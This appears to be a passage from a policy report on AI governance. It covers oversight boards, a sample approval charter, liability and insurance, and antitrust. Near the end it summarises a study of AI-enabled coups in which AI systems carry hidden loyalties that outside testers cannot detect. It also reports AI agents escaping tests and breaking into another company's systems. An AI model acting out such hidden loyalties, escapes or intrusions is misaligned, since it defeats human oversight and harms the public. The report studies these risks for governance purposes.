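| **Who picks them** | Meta at first, now the Board itself | Google | A nominating committee picks half the directors, member groups most of the rest |
| **How votes count** | Equally | It never voted | Equally among directors |
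| **What binds** | Rulings on individual posts | Nothing | Board decisions, through contracts |
| **Who pays** | Meta, through a trust | Google | Businesses that sell and run domain names |
| **Who can end it** | Meta, by not renewing the money | Google | No single group |

A seat with a vote can still give its holder no power. From 1958 to 1972, the ministers of the European Economic Community used weighted votes. France, West Germany and Italy had four each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. A qualified majority was 12 of the 17. Luxembourg's vote could never change the result, because any combination of the other countries' votes was an even number and so either reached 12 without Luxembourg or fell at least two short.

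The number of votes needed for a decision matters as much as how the votes are divided. If developers had four votes on an AI body, governments three and civil society two, and a decision needed five of the nine, any two groups could carry it, so all three would be equally powerful. If it needed six, governments and civil society together would fall one vote short, and developers would have a veto. Before accepting a seat, a group should work out how often its vote could change the result.

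### Meta's Oversight Board

Facebook, now Meta, announced the Board in 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica data scandal and criticism of its part in the violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar. The Board took its first cases in October 2020. Users can appeal to it when they think Meta has wrongly removed a post or left one up, and Meta can also refer hard cases to it.

Meta chose many of the first members of its Oversight Board. One of them writes in *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* (Just Security) that the Board now recruits its own members but still has too many lawyers and too few people from outside North America and Europe.

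The Oversight Board reports that by 2022 it had received more than a million appeals and decided 25 cases, or fewer than one in 40,000. Its total has since passed 200 decisions. It overturned Meta in 14 of its 20 decisions in 2021 and in about 90 per cent of more than 50 in 2023. These rates are a poor measure of how often Meta errs, because the Board picks its cases and Meta often admits a mistake as soon as the Board asks about it.

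The Board's rulings bind Meta only on the post in question. In 2023 it ordered Meta to take down a video in which Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, threatened his opponents with violence. Kenji Yoshino, a law professor on the Board, recalls in Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino (2026), *Is Meta's Oversight Board a Model for AI Governance?*, that members were anxious because Cambodia might have thrown Facebook out. Meta took the video down but declined the Board's non-binding recommendation to suspend Hun Sen's accounts for six months.

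Meta has to answer such advice publicly within 60 days but doesn't have to follow it. By the Board's count, Meta has adopted about three-quarters of more than 300 recommendations, wholly or in part. The count treats a small change in wording the same as a difficult reform, so a company could score well by accepting the easy ones. Even so, Yoshino thinks the recommendations have done more than the rulings, since many rulings correct blunders that nobody at Meta would defend, while recommendations address the causes of those blunders.

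Meta's cross-check programme shows both the use and the limits of this advice. Meta gave extra reviews to posts by celebrities and other prominent users before removing them, so harmful posts stayed up in the meantime. The Oversight Board investigated only after a whistleblower exposed the programme, but its 32 recommendations helped to fix the problem. The Board's five-year review, *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, reports that for 90 per cent of the tasks in the queue, the time to a decision fell by 96 per cent between late 2022 and early 2023. The Board relies on Meta to answer its questions, and says it never gets as much access as it would like.

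In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech without consulting the Oversight Board. Three months later the Board criticised Meta's haste and asked it to study the effects on human rights. The Board could not reverse the changes, because it can only overrule Meta's decisions on individual posts.

Meta replaced fact-checking with community notes, in which users add context to misleading posts. In 2026 the Oversight Board warned that notes could cause harm in countries with repressive governments, violent divisions or large disinformation networks. That September Meta announced tests in 16 Latin American countries. The Oversight Board (2026) credited Meta for testing before a full launch, but said that some of those countries had the risks it had described. It also said it was still waiting for Meta's criteria for judging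 them.

The Board's funding has the same weakness as its mandate. Meta put $130 million into a trust in 2019 and $150 million more in 2022, and in 2024 it promised at least $30 million a year for three years. The trust is irrevocable, so Meta can't take money back after a ruling it dislikes, but it can stop adding more. In April 2026 Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had cut the budget, was referring fewer cases and might pay nothing after 2028. The next month Meta agreed to fund the Board through 2028. heise's *Meta's Oversight Board receives another 13 million US dollars* reports the amount, which is less than half of the earlier yearly minimum. Members who want the Board to survive now have a reason to avoid annoying Meta, even though nobody can dismiss them for a ruling.

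The founders of Meta's Oversight Board hoped that other platforms would join, but none has. Yoshino says that rivals saw the Board as belonging to Meta and could read its published opinions for free. The law professor Kate Klonick, who followed the Board's creation from inside the company, adds that the platforms she spoke to had no comparable scandal to recover from. Yoshino fears that AI companies will also wait for a crisis. If he were starting again, he would have several companies pay from the beginning and would want more than one board, so that none had too much authority.

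Other members are applying their experience to AI. Nossel's *Tying Tech to the Mast* (2026) draws on her time on the Board to assess what effective oversight of AI would require. In an earlier essay, *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, she described Anthropic's principles for its model as "about vibes, not rights". Like Yoshino and Lemos, she complains that nobody can enforce the principles.

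The Board's model would need one large change to work for AI, because the Board corrects mistakes after they happen. That does some good when Meta can restore a post a month late with limited damage, but a developer can't recall published weights. The founding member writing in Just Security therefore wants an AI body that can act before harm occurs. That body would also need binding power over policies and releases, which Meta never gave its Board.

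### Google's nine-day council

On 26 March 2019 Google announced an eight-member Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. It was to meet four times that year and advise on questions such as facial recognition. Its members included a philosopher, a former diplomat, the head of a drone company and Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation.

More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove James because of her statements about transgender people and immigrants. Another member withdrew. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had met.

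Google had picked all eight members and never explained whom each represented. Critics could therefore treat the choice of James as Google's endorsement of her views, while her supporters could say that removing her would leave conservatives without a voice. If outside groups had each chosen their own member, Google could have defended the procedure without defending every person. People would still have objected, but the council might have lasted until its first meeting. Google could also end the council easily because it had no powers, no money of its own and no fixed term.

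### ICANN and the sale of .org

ICANN, which has existed since 1998, makes sure that a web address leads to the same place worldwide and decides which endings, such as .com or .shop, can exist. A nominating committee chooses eight of its 16 voting directors. Groups representing internet businesses, address registries, country domains and ordinary users choose seven, and the chief executive holds the remaining seat. Governments have no vote on the board, but rejecting advice they all agree on requires the votes of 60 per cent of the directors.

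The US government oversaw part of ICANN's work until October 2016. Since then, five groups, including users and governments, have shared the power to recall the whole board. At least four of the five must support a recall.

In April 2020 ICANN's board blocked the sale of the organisation that runs .org by withholding consent, because ICANN's contract gave it a say over the change of control. The Internet Society, a nonprofit, had agreed in November 2019 to sell the organisation to a private equity firm for about $1.1 billion, and many charities with .org addresses feared higher prices and censorship. The board did not act on its own judgement alone, since two weeks before the decision California's attorney general, who supervises ICANN as a charity, had urged it to refuse.

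The refusal worked because a business that runs a domain needs a contract with ICANN to reach the whole internet. A body overseeing AI would have no such leverage over developers unless a law provided it or the few companies that rent out computing power agreed to respect the body's decisions.

ICANN makes rules slowly. It took applications for new domain endings in 2012 and scheduled the next round for April 2026. One policy group spent about five years on the rules for that round. The decision on .org took five months. A body that reviews AI models would have to act much faster than ICANN did in either case, which is feasible only if it applies rules agreed in advance.

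### A study of forty initiatives

MSI Integrity, a nonprofit that grew out of a human rights clinic at Harvard Law School, spent a decade studying voluntary bodies in which companies and civil society set standards together. Its *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) covers 40 international initiatives, in fields from timber and palm oil to online privacy. The researchers compared the initiatives' rules and governance, interviewed participants, evaluated some initiatives in detail and spoke to people in affected communities.

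The researchers concluded that such initiatives had not been effective at holding companies to account, protecting people from abuse or compensating victims. Only 13 per cent had members of the affected population on their governing body. Their standards were often narrow, and their monitoring often failed to find abuses. The researchers still saw value in the initiatives as places to learn and build trust, as long as governments did not treat them as a substitute for regulation.

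The study is better evidence of how the initiatives were designed than of what they achieved. Few of them had measured their effect on the people they were meant to protect, and the researchers had no comparable group of industries without an initiative. Some of the 40 may have prevented harm that nobody recorded. Still, companies can leave a voluntary body that becomes strict. Bengio's compulsory seats would remove that option, so the study's conclusion applies more strongly to the bodies that AI companies set up for themselves.

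### Asking a thousand Americans

The people these initiatives left out are the hardest to represent on AI, since nearly everyone is affected. Polls give a rough idea of what they want. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, cites one in which 86 per cent of Americans supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development. But a board can't decide from a poll whether to release a particular model.

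In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for an AI model. The two organisations selected participants to resemble the adult population in age, gender, income and region. Participants voted on short statements online and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers removed irrelevant and duplicate statements, then kept those that won support across groups with different opinions.

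About half of the resulting ideas overlapped with the principles Anthropic had written. The public's list put more weight on impartiality and on accessibility for disabled people. Anthropic trained a small model on each list, and the one trained on the public's list showed less social bias and did equally well on language and math tests.

When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added a principle from this exercise on respect for disability rights. One principle is a small result from 38,252 votes, though many consultations change nothing. Anthropic alone decided what to keep. Unlike members of a citizens' assembly, the participants never met or questioned an expert, so the exercise collected their existing opinions without showing what they would think after hearing the arguments.

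### Four objections

Critics say that a seat without power mainly helps the company, which can point to its distinguished overseers whenever someone proposes a law. Yoshino also worried about becoming a "heat shield" for Meta. He answers that he has seen no sign that the Board delayed regulation such as the European Union's Digital Services Act, and that even a limited view into Meta is better than none. He has an interest in this conclusion, but the EU did pass the act in 2022, while the Board was operating. His answer holds only if members can tell the public what they see, so a member who has neither a vote nor the right to publish should resign.

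Rich groups can dominate a body even when votes are equal, because they can send full-time staff to every meeting while a charity sends one volunteer. The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, limits this dominance by dividing its members into economic, social and environmental chambers. Each chamber has a third of the votes however many members it has, and those votes are split equally between members from richer and poorer countries. A timber company therefore cannot increase its chamber's share of the vote by persuading fifty suppliers to join. Richer groups can still pay for better preparation, so an AI body should pay for analysts who work for the poorer groups.

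Shared control may also produce deadlock. The US Federal Election Commission has six seats, no party may hold more than three, and it needs four votes to act. When its members split three to three on a complaint, the accused campaign escapes a penalty. The best protection is to decide in advance what happens if the members can't agree. A tie blocks a model's release if the developer needs a majority to approve it, but allows the release if the body needs a majority to stop it. A sensible rule resolves a tie in favor of whichever outcome is easier to reverse.

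The last difficulty is that scientists and lay members know different things. Kevin Frazier, who interviewed Yoshino with Klonick, points out that it is much easier to judge a hateful post than an AI agent that might replace thousands of workers. Lay members may follow the most confident expert, in which case their votes add nothing. It helps to separate technical questions from value judgments. Scientists can estimate how likely a model is to help an amateur make a pathogen, and publish their disagreements. But they have no special authority on whether a better medical assistant is worth that risk. The separation is never perfect, because experts also choose which risks to measure, so lay members need the right to call their own expert.

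### A sample charter

The following charter is an illustration that no government or company has adopted. It assumes a law that bars frontier developers from releasing a new model, or publishing its weights, without the body's approval.

| Question | Rule |
|---|---|
| **Who has seats** | Three independent scientists, two people from civil society, two members of the public, one government appointee and one member from abroad. The developer can speak but not vote. |
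| **Who picks them** | A national academy picks the scientists, and charities that take no money from developers elect two members. A lottery selects the public members. A committee of the legislature picks the government appointee, and a partner country's AI institute picks the member from abroad. |
| **Terms** | Six years, staggered and not renewable, or one year for public members. Only a court can remove a member early, for misconduct. |
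| **Votes** | One each. A launch on the developer's own servers needs five of nine, and publication of weights needs seven. |
| **Pause** | Any two members can delay a release once, for 14 days, to obtain more evidence. |
| **Missed deadline** | If the body has not voted after 30 days, plus any pause, the developer can offer the model to vetted customers only. It can't publish the weights. |
| **Advice** | The developer has to answer other recommendations publicly within 60 days. |
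| **Money** | Developers pay a levy set by law into a trust, three years in advance. |
| **Publication** | Votes, reasons and dissents appear within a week, without details that would help an attacker. |
| **Dissolution** | Only the legislature can dissolve the body, with a year's notice. |

Under the charter, a pause requires objections from two members, because a group of nine will often include a lone objector. If each member wrongly objected to a tenth of safe releases, independently of the others, requiring only one objection would delay 61 per cent of safe releases, while requiring two would delay 23 per cent. The developer has no vote because it already decides what to submit and supplies much of the evidence.

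In a hypothetical case, a developer asks to launch a model on its own servers and to publish the weights a month later. Outside evaluators tried 200 times to bypass the model's safeguards, and one attempt produced useful help with growing a dangerous virus. Two scientists, both public members and the government appointee vote for the launch. The third scientist, both civil society members and the member from abroad vote against it. The launch passes five to four. The members split the same way on publishing the weights, but that proposal fails because it needs seven votes.

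The third scientist has noticed that the evaluators wrote all 200 attempts in English. The scientist and one of the civil society members order a 14-day pause. The evaluators repeat the test in other languages, and nine of 200 attempts succeed. When the body votes again, one scientist and one public member change sides, and the launch fails by six votes to three. The developer receives the reasons and can return with better safeguards or appeal to a judge.

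If the new test had found nothing, the developer would have lost two weeks and launched the model under the original vote. The four dissenters could not have delayed the launch again, but their reasons would have been public. If the model had later caused the harm they described, the five who approved it would have had to explain why they thought the risk was acceptable.

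## Liability, insurance and ownership as economic guardrails

A multi-stakeholder body can block only the releases it reviews. A developer also makes hundreds of smaller choices that no outsider votes on, such as how long to test a model or whether to restart a paused run. Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, can influence all these choices because a company that expects to pay for an accident has a reason to prevent it.

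### How a price on harm changes a decision

Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care and that failure caused the harm. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. American courts use negligence for most accidents and strict liability for a few dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives.

Suppose a developer could isolate its test network properly for $20 million. This would cut the chance of a $2 billion accident from 3 per cent to 1 per cent, and the expected damage from $60 million to $20 million. Under strict liability, the developer would expect to lose $60 million without the precaution and $40 million with it, including the cost of the precaution, so it would isolate the network.

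A negligence rule can lead to the same choice. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand suggested that it is careless to skip a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. The precaution here costs $20 million and prevents $40 million in expected harm, so a court that knew the figures would find the developer careless for skipping it.

But courts rarely know the figures. An essay in Noema explains that AI developers are generally liable only if they skip a well-established precaution and the victims can prove it would have prevented the harm. If the method for isolating the network is new, victims will struggle to show that a reasonable company would have used it, and the developer can avoid spending the $20 million.

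A negligence rule also leaves the remaining 1 per cent risk with the victims. If the release would earn $30 million before these costs, a careful developer makes $10 million under negligence and goes ahead. Under strict liability it would lose $10 million on average, so it holds the model back. Holding it back is the better outcome if the developer's profit captures all the benefit of the release. If hospitals and schools would gain far more than they pay, strict liability could keep a useful model off the market.

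### Where the incentive fails

A company can't pay more in damages than it has. If a disaster would do $1 trillion of damage, a precaution that cuts its yearly chance from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 prevents $900 million of expected harm a year. But a developer with $50 billion in assets can lose only that much, so the precaution is worth just $45 million a year to it, and it will refuse to spend $100 million a year on it. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. Damage on this scale is conceivable. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States about $16 trillion.

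The incentive also weakens when victims struggle to prove what caused the harm. If victims of the $2 billion accident could trace it to the developer only a quarter of the time, isolating the network would save the developer $10 million in expected damages instead of $40 million, and the $20 million precaution would cost more than it saved. Tracing could easily be this difficult if a criminal used several companies' models to write one piece of malware.

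After an existential disaster nobody would be left to sue, and Trout (2024) points out that governments couldn't pay for the damage either. In ordinary cases, customers may have signed away most of their claim. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its total liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). A firm that pays $100,000 a year and loses $10 million because of a faulty model could recover at most 1 per cent of its loss.

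Hugging Face had no such contract with OpenAI, but it still did not go to court over the July break-in. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the records of its agents' actions and to commit $100 million in computing power for the community's defences. OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS published its paper in September.

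### Punitive damages for near misses

*Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* recommends strict liability for some AI harms, compulsory insurance for some uses, and wider use of punitive damages to deal with catastrophic risks that nobody can insure. Punitive damages are sums that a defendant pays on top of compensation for the victim's loss, and a court could use them to make a developer pay for the risk of a disaster before it happens.

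Suppose agents sometimes escape from tests and do $1 million of damage, but one escape in 1,000 causes a $100 billion disaster instead. Each escape then carries $100 million of expected harm for which no victim could collect compensation afterwards. If a court adds $100 million to the damages for every small escape, the developer has the right incentive while it can still pay.

The calculation depends on the figure of 1 in 1,000, which a jury would have to guess. American constitutional law is another obstacle, because the Supreme Court held in 2003 that punitive damages should seldom reach ten times the victim's loss, and here they would be a hundred times that loss. Large penalties would also encourage developers to hide near misses. Anthropic found its models' break-ins by searching its own records, and it would have had less reason to look if each discovery could cost $100 million. A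 large discount for prompt disclosure would reduce this problem.

### The nuclear model

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, after insurers made clear they would not cover commercial reactors at any price utilities could afford. Today each American nuclear plant carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, all US reactor operators contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Their liability is capped at that total, and Congress decides what to do about further damage. After a serious accident, the operators give up most of their legal defences, so victims do not have to prove negligence.

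The government originally promised $500 million, but shared payments from operators later replaced that promise for large reactors. These payments give each operator a stake in how its competitors behave. Suppose six AI developers each carried $1 billion of insurance and each agreed to pay $5 billion after an accident at any of them. Victims would have $31 billion to draw on. Each developer would also have reason to ask how the other five run their tests, because an accident at any of them would cost it $5 billion.

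But $31 billion is only 0.2 per cent of the estimated cost of the pandemic. A cap also leaves part of the original problem unsolved, because no developer would pay for harm above it. Nuclear operators accept federal inspectors in their plants, and a cap for AI developers would be much harder to defend without similar inspections.

CSIS doubts that the nuclear model transfers well to AI. The United States has about a hundred reactors in known places under one regulator, and an accident at one does local damage. A faulty AI model could harm thousands of businesses in different industries at once, so it would be harder for officials to certify which losses came from the same accident. This objection is stronger for everyday errors than for a disaster that starts inside a developer's laboratory, because there are fewer frontier developers than reactors.

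Trout would have the government charge developers directly. Anyone who trained a model using more than a set amount of computing power would pay a fee based on the model's risk, and the government would cover the damage from a disaster. However, governments often undercharge for risk. The federal flood insurance programme did so for decades, and in 2017 Congress cancelled $16 billion of its debt.

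Investors could set the price of AI risk instead. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests that regulators could require developers to issue catastrophe bonds. Investors put up money in advance, receive a yearly payment, and lose their money if a defined disaster happens. Because a separate legal entity holds the money, it would still be available if the developer went bankrupt. However, the contract must define the disaster precisely, and an actual disaster may not fit the definition.

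### Would insurers judge developers better than auditors?

The AI Frontiers essay against letting developers hire their own auditors, republished by the Institute for Law & AI, argues that compulsory liability insurance would put insurers' own capital behind their judgements. An auditor who wrongly approves a dangerous developer keeps the fee, whereas an insurer that underestimates the risk can lose money. For example, an insurer that sells $1 billion of cover for $20 million a year breaks even on average if the yearly chance of a full claim is 2 per cent, but loses an average of $30 million a year if the chance is 5 per cent.

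The insurer therefore has a reason to inspect the developer, charge more for risky behaviour and demand precautions. If the law requires developers to have insurance to operate, insurers can also stop a developer if they all refuse to cover it.

Trout finds encouraging precedents in nuclear power and workplace safety. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers estimated that a serious incident would happen about once in 400 years of operating a reactor, while the latest government report put it at once in 20,000. The insurers were roughly right. After American states made employers liable for injuries at work in the 1910s, insurers sent inspectors into factories, and injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945, though better machinery contributed to that fall. Trout now works for a company that sells AI insurance, but he finished the research before he joined.

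Insurance against cyberattacks is a less encouraging precedent. The law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff, whose work CSIS summarises, conclude that it mostly failed to improve security. Insurers competed on price, asked shallow questions and reimbursed ransoms, which arguably helped to finance more attacks. Trout replies that insurers have recently begun to scan customers' systems continuously and require basic protections.

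According to CSIS, more than 60 insurers filed in 2026 to exclude AI from their policies, and state regulators have approved more than 80 per cent of such requests. One proposed exclusion applies to any "actual or alleged use" of AI. Insurers with approval do not have to use their exclusions, and AIG, for example, has no current plans to do so. Most of these policies cover businesses that use AI, but developers also have trouble getting enough insurance. OpenAI reportedly has at most $300 million of cover for AI risks, and Anthropic is paying a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds.

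Insurers lack the data to price AI risk. AI-related losses have ranged from 812 Canadian dollars, for bad advice from an Air Canada chatbot, to Anthropic's settlement. One faulty model could also produce 10,000 claims at once, and insurers normally rely on customers rarely having accidents at the same time. Trout thinks the concern about data is overstated, because every new risk lacks a history and an AI model is much cheaper to stress-test than a reactor. He worries more that the technology changes too fast for past losses to predict future ones.

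A small policy also gives an insurer little reason to study a large disaster. If a developer has $300 million of cover and the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, the insurer's expected loss is $300,000 a year, barely enough to pay for one good evaluator. With $50 billion of cover, the expected loss would be $50 million, enough for a serious inspection team, but nobody sells that much cover. Insurers are therefore more promising as supervisors of frequent, medium-sized harms than of the catastrophes that most worry Bengio, who has called for compulsory insurance like that required of nuclear operators.

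Trout's answer is a mutual, a nonprofit insurer owned by its customers. Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, proposes a mutual for frontier developers. It would enforce standards, review incidents and pool safety research. It would be more independent than an insurer owned by a single developer, an option that OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly explored. But the members could be lenient with each other, as Nasdaq's dealers were. If a mutual does not work, Trout would let the government make insurance compulsory and more or less force insurers to provide it jointly.

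Insurers can't replace evaluators entirely, because somebody still has to examine the models. Anthropic restricts access to Mythos, so most underwriters can't examine what they would be insuring. Insurance Business' *AI must be blocked until independently audited, says Anthropic chief* quotes the view that compulsory audits would remove the guesswork and let insurers write clearer policies. Insurance and evaluation could work together if the insurer, not the developer, chose and paid the evaluator.

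### The lawsuits of 2026

The Trump administration is relying heavily on liability. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks argue that existing law would work better than new rules. But Eastland finds few precedents on how careful developers must be, or on whether the developer or the customer pays when an AI agent does harm.

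On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face break-in (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). LASST accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer crime law, which forbids knowingly entering a computer system without permission. The nonprofit also relies on a state law, in force since January, that stops a defendant from arguing that its AI "autonomously caused the harm".

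That law removes one excuse, but LASST must still show that OpenAI acted knowingly, so the warnings staff saw in May and June are very important. According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, LASST says OpenAI knew its agents were out of control. OpenAI could answer that knowing agents had escaped a test is different from knowing they would break into Hugging Face.

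LASST must also show that it suffered a loss itself, since the agents hacked a different company. It says that its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public. This argument has some precedent, as California's Supreme Court accepted a similar one from a doctors' association in 2023. LASST sued under the Unfair Competition Law, which does not provide for damages. It wants an order forbidding OpenAI to enter other people's systems without permission, including through its agents. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

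Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June, accusing the company of spurring young people to commit crimes and acts of violence. On 28 September he asked a court in Highlands County for a temporary order that would stop OpenAI from developing models without safeguards from a third party and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. No ruling had surfaced by early December. If Uthmeier won, a county judge would have to decide what counts as an adequate outside safeguard for a frontier model.

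In the broadest suit, filed on 12 November, four nonprofits asked the San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new frontier models. Their lawyers include the founder of LASST. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the nonprofits too rely on the Unfair Competition Law, and that the practices they call unlawful include building AI that improves itself and developing superintelligence. A day after the filing, no defendant had responded and no court had ruled.

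In their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the nonprofits rely heavily on the companies' own words. They quote Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that AI goes "really, really badly". They also cite a statement in Anthropic's share prospectus that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic incident. These admissions are awkward for the defendants and show that the companies believe the technology is dangerous, but they don't show that any existing law forbids it. A judge may well conclude that halting a whole industry is a matter for Congress. If using such statements in court works, executives will also have a reason to stop talking about the risks in public.

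### Control of companies, chips and computing power

Unlike liability, antitrust law can change who controls a company, by blocking mergers, forbidding exclusive deals or, rarely, breaking up a company. In December 2021 the Federal Trade Commission sued to stop Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, from buying Arm, whose designs Nvidia's rivals also use. Nvidia abandoned the purchase two months later.

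Governments find it harder to undo a company's power than to prevent the company from gaining it. The United States sued Google over its dominance of internet search in October 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released, and the judge did not order remedies until September 2025. He barred exclusive deals to distribute Google's search engine and its Gemini AI app but did not break up the company.

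Amazon and Google rent computing power to Anthropic, own part of it and sell AI models that compete with its own. A law could forbid cloud companies to own shares in AI developers, or require them to serve every developer on equal terms. Either rule would make it harder for a cloud company to deny a rival computing power. But having few cloud companies also helps a supervisor, because a stop is much easier to enforce through a handful of suppliers than through hundreds.

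The US government could in theory also direct scarce chips to developers that meet safety conditions. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memo from the Institute for Law & AI, discusses how the president might do this under the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War. The memo calls this unprecedentedly aggressive and unlikely, because no president has used the act's allocation power since the Cold War. The act also protects companies from antitrust suits when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the president has approved. This could cover an agreement to pause or slow the growth of training runs, which might otherwise look like a cartel.

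Public computing capacity gives people outside the large companies access to AI chips. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer, which opened fully in 2025, has 5,448 of them. Elon Musk's xAI had about 200,000 at one site in Memphis that year. A public machine the size of Isambard-AI can't produce a rival frontier model, but academics could use it to test existing models and check developers' safety claims. California's SB 53 also set up a group to plan a public computing cluster.

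Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future* goes further and suggests government-developed AI under democratic oversight, nonprofit developers modelled on Mozilla (the maker of Firefox), and a public fund that owns shares in AI companies and pays dividends to citizens. The fund would spread the profits, but it could make the government more reluctant to supervise those companies. If the fund held 10 per cent of a developer worth $1 trillion, a safety delay that cut the developer's value by 5 per cent would cost the public $5 billion.

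### Few developers or many

Each additional developer makes it harder for any one to dominate, but adds another group that can make a dangerous choice, as the unilateralist's curse predicts. Suppose that each developer has a 2 per cent chance a year of causing a disaster by mistake. Each also has a 10 per cent chance of having a leader who would seize power. Such leaders succeed only if they control more than half of the developers, all of which are equally strong. If these events are independent, the risks are:

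| Developers | Disaster by mistake | Successful seizure of power |
|---|---|---|
| **One** | 2.0% | 10.0% |
| **Three** | 5.9% | 2.8% |
| **Five** | 9.6% | 0.9% |
| **Nine** | 16.6% | 0.1% |

If an accident and a seizure of power are equally bad, three developers are safer than one or five. Someone who thinks a seizure of power is more than about twice as bad as an accident should prefer five to three. The first few competitors do most to prevent a seizure of power, while each later one adds almost as much accident risk as the one before.

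The real trade-off could be better or worse than this. Competition may make every developer more careless, which would raise the 2 per cent as the number of developers grows. But rivals can also build defences against each other's mistakes, such as tools that repair software flaws before attackers find them. Developers that all rent from the same cloud company are also less independent than assumed in the table.

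Publishing a model's weights spreads control as widely as possible, because anyone with enough computers can then run and alter the model. Keep The Future Human warns that users can remove most safety measures from such a model. It also argues that open models are unlikely to break up the industry, since Microsoft, Apple and Google still dominate operating systems despite free alternatives. But open weights let outside researchers study a model without the developer's permission, which is a strong reason to publish the weights of models that evaluators find harmless.

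Compulsory insurance tends to have the opposite effect. If every developer had to carry $50 billion of cover, only the largest could stay in business, and a law meant to improve safety would have concentrated power. Lawmakers could avoid much of this by tying the required cover to what a model can do. A start-up with a tool for reading X-rays might need $10 million of cover, while a company of any size would need billions if its model could take over a defended network.

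## Staff, whistleblowers and public pressure

A leader who can pay every fine and outlast every lawsuit still needs soldiers to follow orders, officials to release money and engineers to train models. If enough of them refuse, the leader's plan fails, even if the law allows it.

### Why power has needed many hands

In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin and made Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing official, chancellor of Germany. Civil servants refused to work for him, the central bank refused to pay him, and a general strike stopped the trains and cut off the city's electricity. Kapp gave up after four days.

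Refusing an order can alert the public even when it does not block the order. In October 1973 President Nixon told his attorney general to dismiss Archibald Cox, the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned instead, and his deputy also refused. The next official in line dismissed Cox, but the refusals showed the public that something was badly wrong. The outcry forced Nixon to hand over some of his secret tapes and accept a new prosecutor.

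Blocking an order requires almost everyone who could carry it out to refuse, but one person may be enough to expose it. Suppose a secret and illegal project needs 100 engineers, and each has a 5 per cent chance of warning someone outside. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does is 99.4 per cent. With ten engineers it is about 40 per cent, and with two it is about 10 per cent. Real colleagues influence each other, so 100 engineers are less of a safeguard than this suggests, but secrets are still much easier to keep when fewer people know them.

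### How AI could replace the people who might refuse

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, argue that advanced AI could let one person or a small group seize a country without winning many supporters. They describe a path that begins with ordinary business decisions:

1. **Few projects remain at the frontier.** Costs rise, a project whose AI speeds up its own research pulls ahead, or a government merges the projects into one.
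2. **Access narrows inside the project.** The developer keeps dangerous abilities from the public and most staff, but its chief executive or the head of state demands unrestricted use.
3. **AI replaces the researchers.** Only a few leaders still know what the systems can do.
4. **The systems become loyal to a leader.** The leader tells them to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation, which passes it on.
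5. **Governments and armies adopt the systems.** Outside testers have weaker AI and can't find the hidden loyalty.

In the report's illustration, Dr Nathan Reeves runs a single American AI project in 2030. He replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, and orders them to build a hidden loyalty to him into every new system. The armed forces then deploy drones and tanks that are secretly loyal to him. When the president escalates a foreign conflict, Reeves has robots surround the White House.

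Davidson and colleagues expect the largest AI company to be able to perform about 10²³ operations a second in 2030. Estimates for a human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI were as efficient as a brain, the company could run a workforce of between a million and ten billion AI copies.

A coup can happen even if nobody planned one at the start. In another of the report's examples, engineers want ethical limits on an AI that will replace senior staff, but managers reject the limits because they would harm productivity. The AI then follows any legal instruction, including one to make its successors secretly loyal.

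The path could fail at several points. It requires AI far more capable than what existed in 2025, although part of that gap has closed. In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of its code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But Anthropic's engineers still direct and review that work, so they could notice an attempt to tamper with a model.

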